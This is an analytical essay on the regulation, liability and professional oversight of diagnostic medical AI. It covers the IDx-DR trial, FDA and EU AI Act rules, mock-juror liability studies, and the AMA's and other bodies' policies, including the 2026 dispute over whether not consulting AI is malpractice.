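The FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth condition, where it uses the concept to explain why software for urgent decisions remains a device. A clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the basis for an alert. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the FDA for supporting this concern with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. That is weak support for a rule about medicine, but experiments by Dratsch, Jabbour and Qazi have since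 found the same problem in clinicians.

### A diagnosis without a doctor's review

Developers of autonomous diagnostic AI cannot rely on a clinician to catch errors, so they must show that the system is accurate enough without one. In April 2018 the FDA authorised the first such system in any field of medicine, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore). It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness.

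For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues recruited 900 people at ten primary care sites who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, which specialists at a reading centre graded without seeing the AI's result. Both the AI and the specialists produced usable results for 819 people.

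| Specialists' grading | AI flagged | AI cleared |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or none (621) | 65 | 556 |

Adjusted for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients, the AI's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The specialists' grading was incomplete for another 40 people. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the 85% target.

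According to Clinical Lab Products, each result from the system is either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to repeat the test in 12 months. A specialist therefore checks the 65 false alarms, but nobody checks the 25 missed cases unless the patient develops symptoms or returns for the next test. The system did flag all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

The case for accepting those misses is strong, because the alternative is often no examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, measured against the same grading scale, found between 33% and 73% of such cases. Those studies had different patients, so they do not show how specialists would have done in this trial. Another reason for caution is that Abràmoff founded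 the company that makes the system.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, permits the original system to be used with only one model of camera and only on adults without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It warns that the system does not check for other diseases, including glaucoma. In the trial, the AI did not flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. An eye doctor who examined the same people might have noticed it. If the photographs are too poor for a result, staff must retest or refer the patient, because poor images can be a sign of eye disease. Of the 33 people whose photographs were too poor, ten had more than mild retinopathy.

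The FDA has since cleared similar systems, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* reports that the latter had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 91.4% in a study of 531 people.

Abràmoff told the American Medical Association (AMA) that primary care doctors who use his system hand over the decision about the eye examination, so the AI's creator should be liable for its performance. His company took that position early on, and he says it is now AMA policy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this contractual arrangement innovative but exceptional. A doctor would still be liable for their own mistakes, such as testing a patient who already has a diagnosis or failing to pass on a referral.

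A patient whose retinopathy the AI missed might have trouble winning a claim against the manufacturer. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* suggests product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product. But a system with 87% sensitivity misses about one case in eight even when it works as labeled. The patient would have to show that the miss came from a defect, such as a coding error or inadequate data, and not from the error rate the FDA had accepted.

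### Examining generative AI like a physician

IDx-DR answers one question about one disease, so a single trial can measure most of what matters. By contrast, an LLM can discuss any illness and may word its answer differently each time. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might assess such software. Comments closed in October. The paper is not guidance and does not change any rules.

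*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, describes the FDA's proposal, which would first rate each function on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department would rank high for harm, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer count as less directive.

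The assessment would resemble a doctor's training. Medical schools and licensing bodies cannot test a physician on every possible patient, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills and then watch the physician at work. The FDA would similarly start with standard tests of the finished product in ten areas, including recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions and not settling on a diagnosis too early. False confidence and sending every patient to hospital would both count as safety failures.

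Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. They could run the software in the background without showing clinicians its answers, have it interview actors, or conduct a trial with patients. Where a question has no single right answer, they could compare the software with a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". The last option would be a fairly low standard for an AI meant to overrule specialists.

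The FDA cites a licensing proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, so two opponents in the dispute over autonomous AI agree that it needs something like a licence. The comparison with licensing physicians is limited, however, because a company can replace the LLM inside a product overnight after the product has passed its tests. The FDA is considering repeat tests after such changes, and asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would catch faults that no earlier test could predict, but some patients would be exposed to those faults before they were caught.

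### What European law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes much diagnostic software as high-risk, mainly software that an outside body must assess under the EU's medical-device rules. Its main provisions on checking are these:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 13) | Developers must make the system clear enough for users to interpret its output, and must state its accuracy and limits |
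| Human oversight (Article 14) | Developers must design the system so that a person can understand its limits and disregard, override or stop it |
| Automation bias (Article 14) | The design must help that person stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output |
| Staff (Article 26) | Hospitals must give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |

These provisions make the ability to check the output a requirement, whereas under the American exemption it is a way to avoid regulation. They still do not require an interpretable model. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since the physicians in Qazi's study were still vulnerable to wrong advice after their training. The requirement that overseers have authority could matter more, because nurses who need a physician's permission to dismiss a sepsis alert are competent to oversee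 it but lack the authority.

The EU AI Act gives patients only a limited right to an explanation. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) argues that the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven recommendations, but does not specify what a meaningful explanation would contain. However, Article 86 covers only uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include emergency triage. Most diagnostic devices are high-risk under a separate provision, so a patient whose doctor relied on software that reads scans may have no claim under Article 86.

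Ankolekar also considers the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people safeguards against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Most diagnostic AI falls outside this rule because a clinician formally makes the decision. A doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis without checking it may therefore remove the patient's claim to an explanation while adding no real protection.

Most of these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act's original timetable, they start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028, and the following month it proposed moving medical devices out of the group that the high-risk rules cover directly. On either timetable, a hospital using diagnostic AI in December 2026 does not have to meet the Act's oversight rules for devices. The medical-device rules and the GDPR already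 apply, as does a general duty, in effect since February 2025, to make sure that staff understand the AI they use. The Commission has proposed softening that duty too.

Gitau notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible when a clinician and an AI reach a wrong diagnosis together. According to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, EU law also does not make manufacturers more liable when they claim more autonomy for their products. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and should make claims against developers easier.

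### Where a doctor is exposed

American legislators have also done little about liability for AI errors, so ordinary malpractice law applies. A patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this caused harm. A wrong diagnosis is not enough. With AI there are four possibilities:

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
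|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | Little exposure, because the patient gets the right diagnosis | Exposed if a competent doctor would have noticed the error |
| Doctor rejects it | Exposed if a competent doctor would have accepted it, with the AI's correct answer on record | Little exposure, because the patient avoids the error |

A doctor who follows wrong AI advice faces the greatest legal risk when the advice was unusual. In *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (2026), Littrell quotes Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, as saying that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care, and whose patient then does badly, has by definition violated that standard. If the patient does well, nobody sues, so the doctor gets no legal credit for following better advice. Anderson expects this imbalance to slow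 the adoption of AI.

On this reasoning, a doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives standard care should be safe from liability even if the AI was right. Experiments with members of the public suggest that a jury might disagree.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, participants did not judge doctors less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

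Michael Bernstein and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025) had more than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The brain-bleed figures below come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) and from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology AI.

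| What participants were told | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, with the error rate of its all-clears | 34.0% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist missed the bleed every time, but the share of people who sided with the patient was 23 points higher when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag than when the AI had missed the bleed too. In the lung-cancer case, the share was 78.7% when the AI had flagged the cancer and about 64% when the AI had missed it.

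The error rate made such a difference because participants were judging with hindsight, and the one flag they saw was correct. When few patients have the disease, even an accurate AI can raise as many false flags as true ones. Radiologists using it therefore have to reject many flags to protect healthy patients from needless tests and treatment, but a jury never hears about the flags they rejected correctly.

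How a radiologist reads a scan may also affect whether jurors blame them for an error. Bernstein's group later gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist rejected a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% blamed the radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and 53% blamed the one who looked twice. Having doctors record an answer before they see the AI's could therefore protect them legally, even though it has not reliably made their diagnoses more accurate. A second look also takes some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

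These participants read short summaries without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, either of which could change a verdict. The results also apply mainly to countries with juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability, and those experts may know how often an AI is wrong.

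### Whether failing to consult AI is malpractice

In September 2026 an OpenAI executive said that not getting a second opinion from AI is already malpractice. Under the customary standard of care, that would be true only if competent doctors in the same field now routinely consulted AI about diagnoses like the one in dispute.

In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, reported by Littrell, 81% said they used AI professionally. This is the best figure for the claim that most doctors check their diagnoses with AI, but it doesn't establish the claim because it could include doctors who use AI only to write up notes. The patient would also have to show that consulting AI would probably have changed the outcome. That is difficult given Goh's trial, in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference, though newer models may help more.

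Following professional custom is not always a complete defence. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two ophthalmologists liable for failing to give a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although their profession did not normally test people her age. The court reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless and that the disease could blind her. Someone could argue the same about a chatbot that takes a minute to consult, but other courts have rarely followed the decision, and consulting AI can do harm. Clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did worse with a biased model than with none. The claim is therefore wrong as a general statement of current law.

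Anderson's prediction that AI will "eventually" become the standard of care is more plausible, particularly because he expects it to happen piecemeal. Custom could change first for a narrow task where trials show a clear benefit and most specialists already use the software. It would probably change much later for open-ended diagnosis, where doctors use different LLMs in different ways and developers keep replacing the models.

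### How liability encourages deference

Under the present standard, a doctor who disagrees with an AI leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use if the AI was right. The doctor is legally safer following the AI's flag, or at least ordering another test. Anderson's point implies the opposite for unusual advice, so doctors may now have a legal incentive to accept AI findings that lead to more caution and to ignore those that depart from normal practice.

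If AI became the standard of care, the pressure to defer would be stronger. Imaging Technology News suggests that a doctor who disregarded the AI could then be liable for the resulting harm, while one who followed wrong advice might avoid liability. Suppose an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and compare three doctors who use it:

| Doctor | Right diagnoses | Wrong after following the AI | Wrong after overruling it |
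|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Overturns 80 right answers, corrects 40 wrong ones | 860 | 60 | 80 |
| Overturns 20 right answers, corrects 60 wrong ones | 940 | 40 | 20 |

If following the AI protects doctors from liability, they can be sued only for the cases in the last column. This rule would usefully discourage the second doctor from overriding the AI, since that doctor's patients would do better if the doctor always accepted its answers. But it would also discourage the third doctor, and 40 fewer patients per 1,000 would then be diagnosed correctly. The 60 patients whom this doctor saves from a wrong answer would have no reason to sue, so a court would see only the 20 mistakes the doctor makes by overriding the AI.

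Courts could reduce this pressure by judging whether a doctor had good reasons at the time for overruling the AI, and by letting juries hear how often the AI is wrong. Hospitals would need to keep the evidence, including records of AI flags that their doctors correctly rejected.

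## How clinicians and professional bodies have responded

Professional bodies broadly agree that a clinician should make the final diagnosis and be responsible for it. They disagree about whether an AI must explain its output or only be shown to be accurate, and about whether it may ever report a scan without a doctor. Their statements are also not equally binding. A medical association's policy mostly commits it to lobbying, whereas a regulator can take away the licence of a doctor who ignores its guidance.

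### The American Medical Association

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its first policy on AI in June 2018, choosing the term "augmented intelligence" over "artificial intelligence." Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* describes the report behind this choice. The association expected computers to add to clinicians' decision-making rather than replace it, and it still uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence."

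Jesse Ehrenfeld, then an AMA board member, said in the association's announcement that AI combined with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could outperform either alone. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, this was true only where the human performed better than the AI, so Ehrenfeld may be right about some kinds of diagnosis and wrong about others.

A year later, according to HealthExec's *AMA updates advocacy aims for AI in healthcare*, the AMA opposed making the use of AI a condition of a doctor's licence or payment, and opposed penalties for doctors who avoided it. Nashville Medical News reported that the same policies would make developers of autonomous diagnostic AI liable for its errors, and anyone who made the use of AI compulsory liable for the harm this caused. These rules protect doctors, but they also place liability on whoever was best placed to prevent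 the error. For example, a hospital that ordered its staff to follow a sepsis alert would have to pay if the treatment injured a patient.

In 2025 the AMA called for clinical AI to be explainable. Its main reason was that an unexplained result takes the clinician's training out of the decision, while the clinician may still feel obliged to act on it. Healthcare News' *AMA Adopts Policy Aimed at Ensuring Transparency in AI Tools* defines an explainable tool as one that provides explanations physicians and other qualified people can interpret and act on, along with data on its safety and efficacy. The AMA wanted an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, to decide whether a tool met this standard. It also said that an explanation was no substitute for clinical trials.

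An explanation can meet this standard without being faithful. GPT-4V's fluent arguments for another network's skin diagnoses might meet it, even though they made lay people more likely to follow wrong diagnoses. A classifier with excellent trial results but no explanation would not. A hospital that bought only explainable tools could therefore turn down the more accurate product, as London warned.

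Some AMA members had already doubted that doctors could know so much about their software. MDedge reports that at the AMA's 2024 meeting Christopher Libby, an emergency physician and informatics specialist in Los Angeles, objected that AI is already part of many medical products in ways that physicians may not know about or understand. The AMA partly addressed his objection in 2025. Its *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* describes a decision to press for clear disclosure to clinicians whenever AI plays a part in care. For a radiologist, that could mean a label on every scan whose position in the queue was set by software.

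The AMA put more weight on sources in June 2026. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA wants physicians to have "sufficient information" to make sound decisions, which for some tools would include the data sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence. This works well for an LLM that recommends a drug, because the doctor can look up the trial it cites, but poorly for an image classifier, because no publication supports its reading of a particular mole. Sources can also mislead, as they did for the physicians who accepted most of an LLM's wrong advice when it came with a citation.

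In its summary of the same meeting, the AMA described AI as an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". But the delegates set conditions for AI that works autonomously or nearly so, including in diagnosis. Developers would need auditable data showing that the AI was safe and effective, and the AI would have to fit into a physician-led team and work at the treating physician's direction. IDx-DR could probably meet these conditions, because a primary care doctor decides whom to test and receives the result. A service that diagnosed people who had no doctor could not meet them, however accurate it was, even though those people may have the most to gain from it.

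The delegates asked more of insurers. When an insurer uses AI to refuse payment for care, the AMA wants the insurer to give the physician and patient the software's clinical logic, evidence and version history. It also wants audits at least once a year and after any significant change to the model. The delegates did not set a timetable at that meeting for auditing software that suggests diagnoses, although a wrong diagnosis can do as much harm as a refused claim.

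### What the AMA thinks doctors are for

In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework about the role of doctors rather than the design of software. It gives physicians five responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession (Advisory Board, 2026). The last includes preserving clinical expertise in future generations, according to AMA's *Defining the physician’s role in the digital and AI era of medicine*. A medical school could cite this to support the AI-free training that Bajaj and Sakran want.

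The AMA's framework allows for large changes in who does what. Owens quotes its introduction, where the AMA says it expects individual tasks to change while physicians' responsibilities stay "remarkably stable". The AMA expects work to move between physicians, other staff, patients and technology, with physicians helping to decide where their expertise is most valuable. It says patients will still rely on physicians for "the synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide.

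Researchers can test whether an AI is capable of synthesis and discernment. In the Boston emergency study, o1 made better diagnoses than two physicians did from the same untidy records. Accountability is a duty that a person or a company takes on, and we cannot use accuracy scores to decide who should have it. The framework's case for physicians therefore depends on accountability, because its first two points become weaker as AI improves.

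*AI and the Practice of Medicine*, a report from the American Medical Association's (AMA) Center for Digital Health and AI, covers physicians' responsibility for patient care. Separately, the AMA has proposed a liability framework for clinical AI and called for clear accountability when it is used.

The AMA has also tried to reserve the title of doctor for humans. In a press release, it distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine, and said that AI can augment physicians "but don't call it doctor". Its answer in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is "Not AI". A rule about titles could benefit patients, who may assume that an "AI doctor" has a doctor's training and duties. But a company could obey such a rule and still sell software that diagnoses people unsupervised, because the rule only restricts what the company may call its product.

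An October 2026 framework for agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps with little supervision, is more open to autonomous systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports that the framework sets out four questions to guide liability and licensure. If AI can earn authority through evidence, authority does not belong to physicians by right, and the remaining question is how much evidence is enough. This position is hard to reconcile with the June statement that AI should not make decisions autonomously.

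### The dispute of September 2026

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, had taken a similar position in 2024. In a policy paper summarised in Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024), the college said that AI should enhance human intelligence and not supplant it. In practice this means a physician makes the decision. It does not settle how much the physician must do first, since a doctor who approved every AI diagnosis after a glance would still be the one deciding.

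Both associations soon faced the opposite claim, that a doctor who decides without AI is negligent. Littrell reports that Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's sales to government, told the Make America Healthy Again Summit in Washington on 29 September 2026, "It is medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today." OpenAI and Anthropic were among the summit's sponsors.

Speaking later at the summit alongside Vice President JD Vance, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him in a meeting that doctors who make a diagnosis or write a prescription "without at least checking AI" are now committing malpractice.

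Kennedy argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which an AI can read but a physician with six minutes for the visit cannot. That is a fair point, since the physician would have to read nearly three pages a second. The AI would have read more of the record, but a doctor may know things that nobody wrote down, such as how ill the patient looks. The shortage of time is also at least as good a reason to use AI to find what matters in the record as to ask it for a diagnosis.

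The next day six organisations replied in a joint statement. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) lists the signatories as the AMA, the ACP, the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the American College of Surgeons. Without naming anyone, the organisations objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than physicians, or that physicians cannot be trusted to decide without consulting it first. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust".

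In their statement, the six organisations say that physicians ask questions, take account of a patient's circumstances, exercise judgment and accept responsibility. They also welcome AI's potential and call for caution. This is a reasonable reply to Millon, because he was turning a commercial product into a professional duty, but a weaker reply to Kennedy. He was praising second opinions, which the organisations do not oppose, and they answered partly by objecting to the idea that AI should replace physicians' expertise. They also argued that such claims might damage trust, but offered no evidence that the claims were false. If an AI's second opinion caught many errors, patients would be better off knowing it, even if they then trusted their doctors a little less.

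The AMA's 2019 policy applies more directly to the malpractice claim than the joint statement does. The AMA had already opposed penalising doctors for avoiding AI, and a legal duty to consult AI would penalise them for that.

### Radiologists, regulators and nurses

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, also chose the term "augmented intelligence" for a 2019 statement. Radiologists' organisations have had to be more specific, because companies already sell software that can read scans on its own. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for a product that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal.

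Two years earlier, in 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America had opposed this kind of autonomy. They told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and monitoring. In 2024 the two societies joined the European Society of Radiology and their Canadian and Australasian counterparts in a statement on buying and monitoring AI, which included ways to judge whether a tool might be suitable for autonomous use. Neither document makes explainability a condition of autonomous use. A hospital following them would focus on testing tools locally and checking that their performance did not decline.

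In 2023 a Swedish breast-screening trial reported that AI had cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% while detecting a similar number of cancers. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists responded that radiologists were irreplaceable and would become a formidable force with AI's help. The trial supports the claim that AI can help radiologists. It also showed that a screening programme can manage with far fewer readings by radiologists, but not that it can manage without them.

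The clearest disagreement about explanation is in Australia. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists states in its ethical principles for AI that a doctor must be able to interpret the basis for a result. Ahpra, the agency that regulates Australian health professionals, set a less demanding standard in 2024. It says practitioners should understand a tool well enough to use it safely, including how its developers trained and tested it and where it should not be used. A radiologist who used an opaque nodule detector with good published results could meet Ahpra's standard but not the college's. Ahpra's standard is easier to follow and better supported by evidence, because heat maps did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment.

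Regulators agree more about responsibility. Ahpra and Britain's General Medical Council hold doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, went further in 2024. It said that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to give a reason, and that following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. It also said that a doctor who departs from a recommendation should record why.

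If a board would accept "this software is right about 95% of such scans" as a reason, a doctor can defer to an opaque AI and comply with the guidance. Otherwise, the guidance rules out deferring to an opaque AI, even where deferring would lead to fewer wrong diagnoses. In either case, hospitals could use the required records of departures to learn how often their doctors are right to overrule the software. But the duty to record departures also makes disagreement slower than agreement, unless the board expects an equally full note from doctors who agree with the AI.

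Nurses' organisations object instead that others decide whether nurses may disagree at all. National Nurses United's 2024 bill of rights on AI includes a right for nurses to exercise their professional judgment. The American Nurses Association, a professional body, said in 2022 that nurses remain accountable for their practice even when a system fails. Together, these positions reveal a gap in the physicians' policies. The AMA wants AI to work under physicians' leadership, but the nurse who needed a physician's approval to dismiss a false sepsis alert already worked under that arrangement. The authority to dismiss the alert herself would have helped her more.

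### What clinicians do and want

Doctors' use of AI has grown faster than the policies on it. In the AMA's surveys, 38% of physicians used AI in 2023, about two-thirds did by 2025 (Health IT Answers, *AMA Launches Center for Digital Health and AI*), and 81% did in the 2026 survey. In a 2024 Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 British doctors, 29% had used AI in the previous year. The questions differed, so the gap between the two countries may be smaller than it looks.

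Diagnosis accounts for only a small part of this use. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* gives these figures from the AMA's 2026 survey:

| Purpose | Physicians who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of research or standards of care | 39% |
| Creating treatment plans | 30% |
| Documenting visits | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 17% |

EMARKETER describes the figures as shares of physicians who use AI, which would mean that only about 14% of all respondents used it for diagnosis. If Millon were right, most American doctors would be committing malpractice. But the 17% probably understates AI's influence. A doctor who asks a chatbot to summarise the research on a puzzling symptom may well be looking for a diagnosis, and a radiologist may not think they "use" the software that reorders the day's scans.

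Doctors' enthusiasm for AI has grown along with their use of it, but many still have doubts. In an early AMA survey, 65% of physicians saw an advantage in AI tools, but 70% were at least as concerned as they were excited. By 2025, a quarter were more concerned than excited, and their worries included privacy, reliability and safety. In the 2026 survey, 85% wanted a say in which AI their practice adopted, and many named clear liability rules as a priority for regulators.

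According to EMARKETER, 99% of physicians in a 2026 survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, said that doctors should keep the final say over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. Asked where AI is most valuable, 92% chose reducing administrative work over making clinical decisions.

The doctors whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed in 1981 also gave authority the lowest rating, so this preference has lasted through several generations of software. It is good evidence of what doctors will accept but poor evidence of what would be best for patients, because the respondents were judging whether to give up their own authority. The question also groups doctors who would overrule an AI every day with those who would do so once a year, although their patients could fare very differently.

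### The argument from accountability

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, whose own research has shown AI outscoring doctors, offered a defence of the doctor's role in October 2026 that does not depend on doctors diagnosing better. UVA Research News quotes their article at length. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI can match or exceed doctors at naming a disease from written cases and records.
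2. Deciding what to do about the disease has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept.
3. Guidelines and trials favour the kinds of patient that researchers studied, so good care often departs from the technically correct answer.
4. Someone must answer for that departure, and an AI cannot.
5. So the clinician's lasting role is to own the risk of acting under uncertainty.

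Parsons and Rodman also think accountability improves decisions. A doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

The second and third steps are convincing. A frail 85-year-old with a small lung clot may reasonably refuse a drug that guidelines recommend, and a doctor who knows her can help her decide. The claim about incentives is less convincing. Having something to lose makes doctors careful, but partly to protect themselves. Those who fear blame may order tests the patient doesn't need, or follow an AI's flag because disagreeing would look bad in court.

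The fourth step also needs more support. An AI cannot be held accountable for a decision, but the company that sells it can. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, accepts liability for the system's results. But accountability involves more than paying compensation for a missed diagnosis. It also includes meeting the patient to explain what went wrong and changing the care plan, which a company won't usually do.

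Parsons and Rodman add a condition that many policies lack. They write that a clinician really owns a decision only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. A doctor who signs off 200 AI diagnoses a day would not meet this condition but would still take the blame. Elish, a researcher who studied the hospital sepsis system, calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A hospital that accepted Parsons and Rodman's condition would have to give doctors enough time to think about each decision or stop describing them as responsible for it.

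### Safety or status

Readers may well suspect that doctors' organisations adopted all these policies to protect doctors. The AMA represents physicians and has campaigned for years against letting nurse practitioners work independently, using the same language of physician-led care that it uses about AI. In June 2026 its delegates ordered a study of licences for autonomous AI, including the effects on the profession as well as on patients' relationship with their doctors. Whyte has been open about wanting influence, saying in Fierce Healthcare's *AMA launches initiative in bid for AI policy leadership* that "the aperture is closing" on the association's chance to lead.

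The stated reasons are still serious. The AMA told the US Senate that physicians' expertise is essential for judging whether AI meets healthcare's standards, and hospitals need people who can tell when software has gone wrong. As Whyte pointed out, some of the studies behind the *JAMA* essay were simulations. Doctors also have good reason to insist on control over decisions that courts will hold them liable for. Their opponents have financial interests too. OpenAI would gain customers if every doctor had to consult a chatbot, and two of the *JAMA* essay's authors have money in companies that could profit from its conclusions.

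Supporters' motives cannot settle whether a policy is right, but it helps to ask what evidence would lead them to drop it. The demands for trials, audits and monitoring do well by this measure, because a good enough AI could meet them. They would also protect patients even if every doctor who voted for them acted out of self-interest. The rule that a treating physician must direct any autonomous AI does worse, because no trial result could satisfy it. Parsons and Rodman give a reason for such a rule in treatment decisions, but it is much harder to find one for reading the retinal photograph of a person with diabetes who has no doctor to direct the test.
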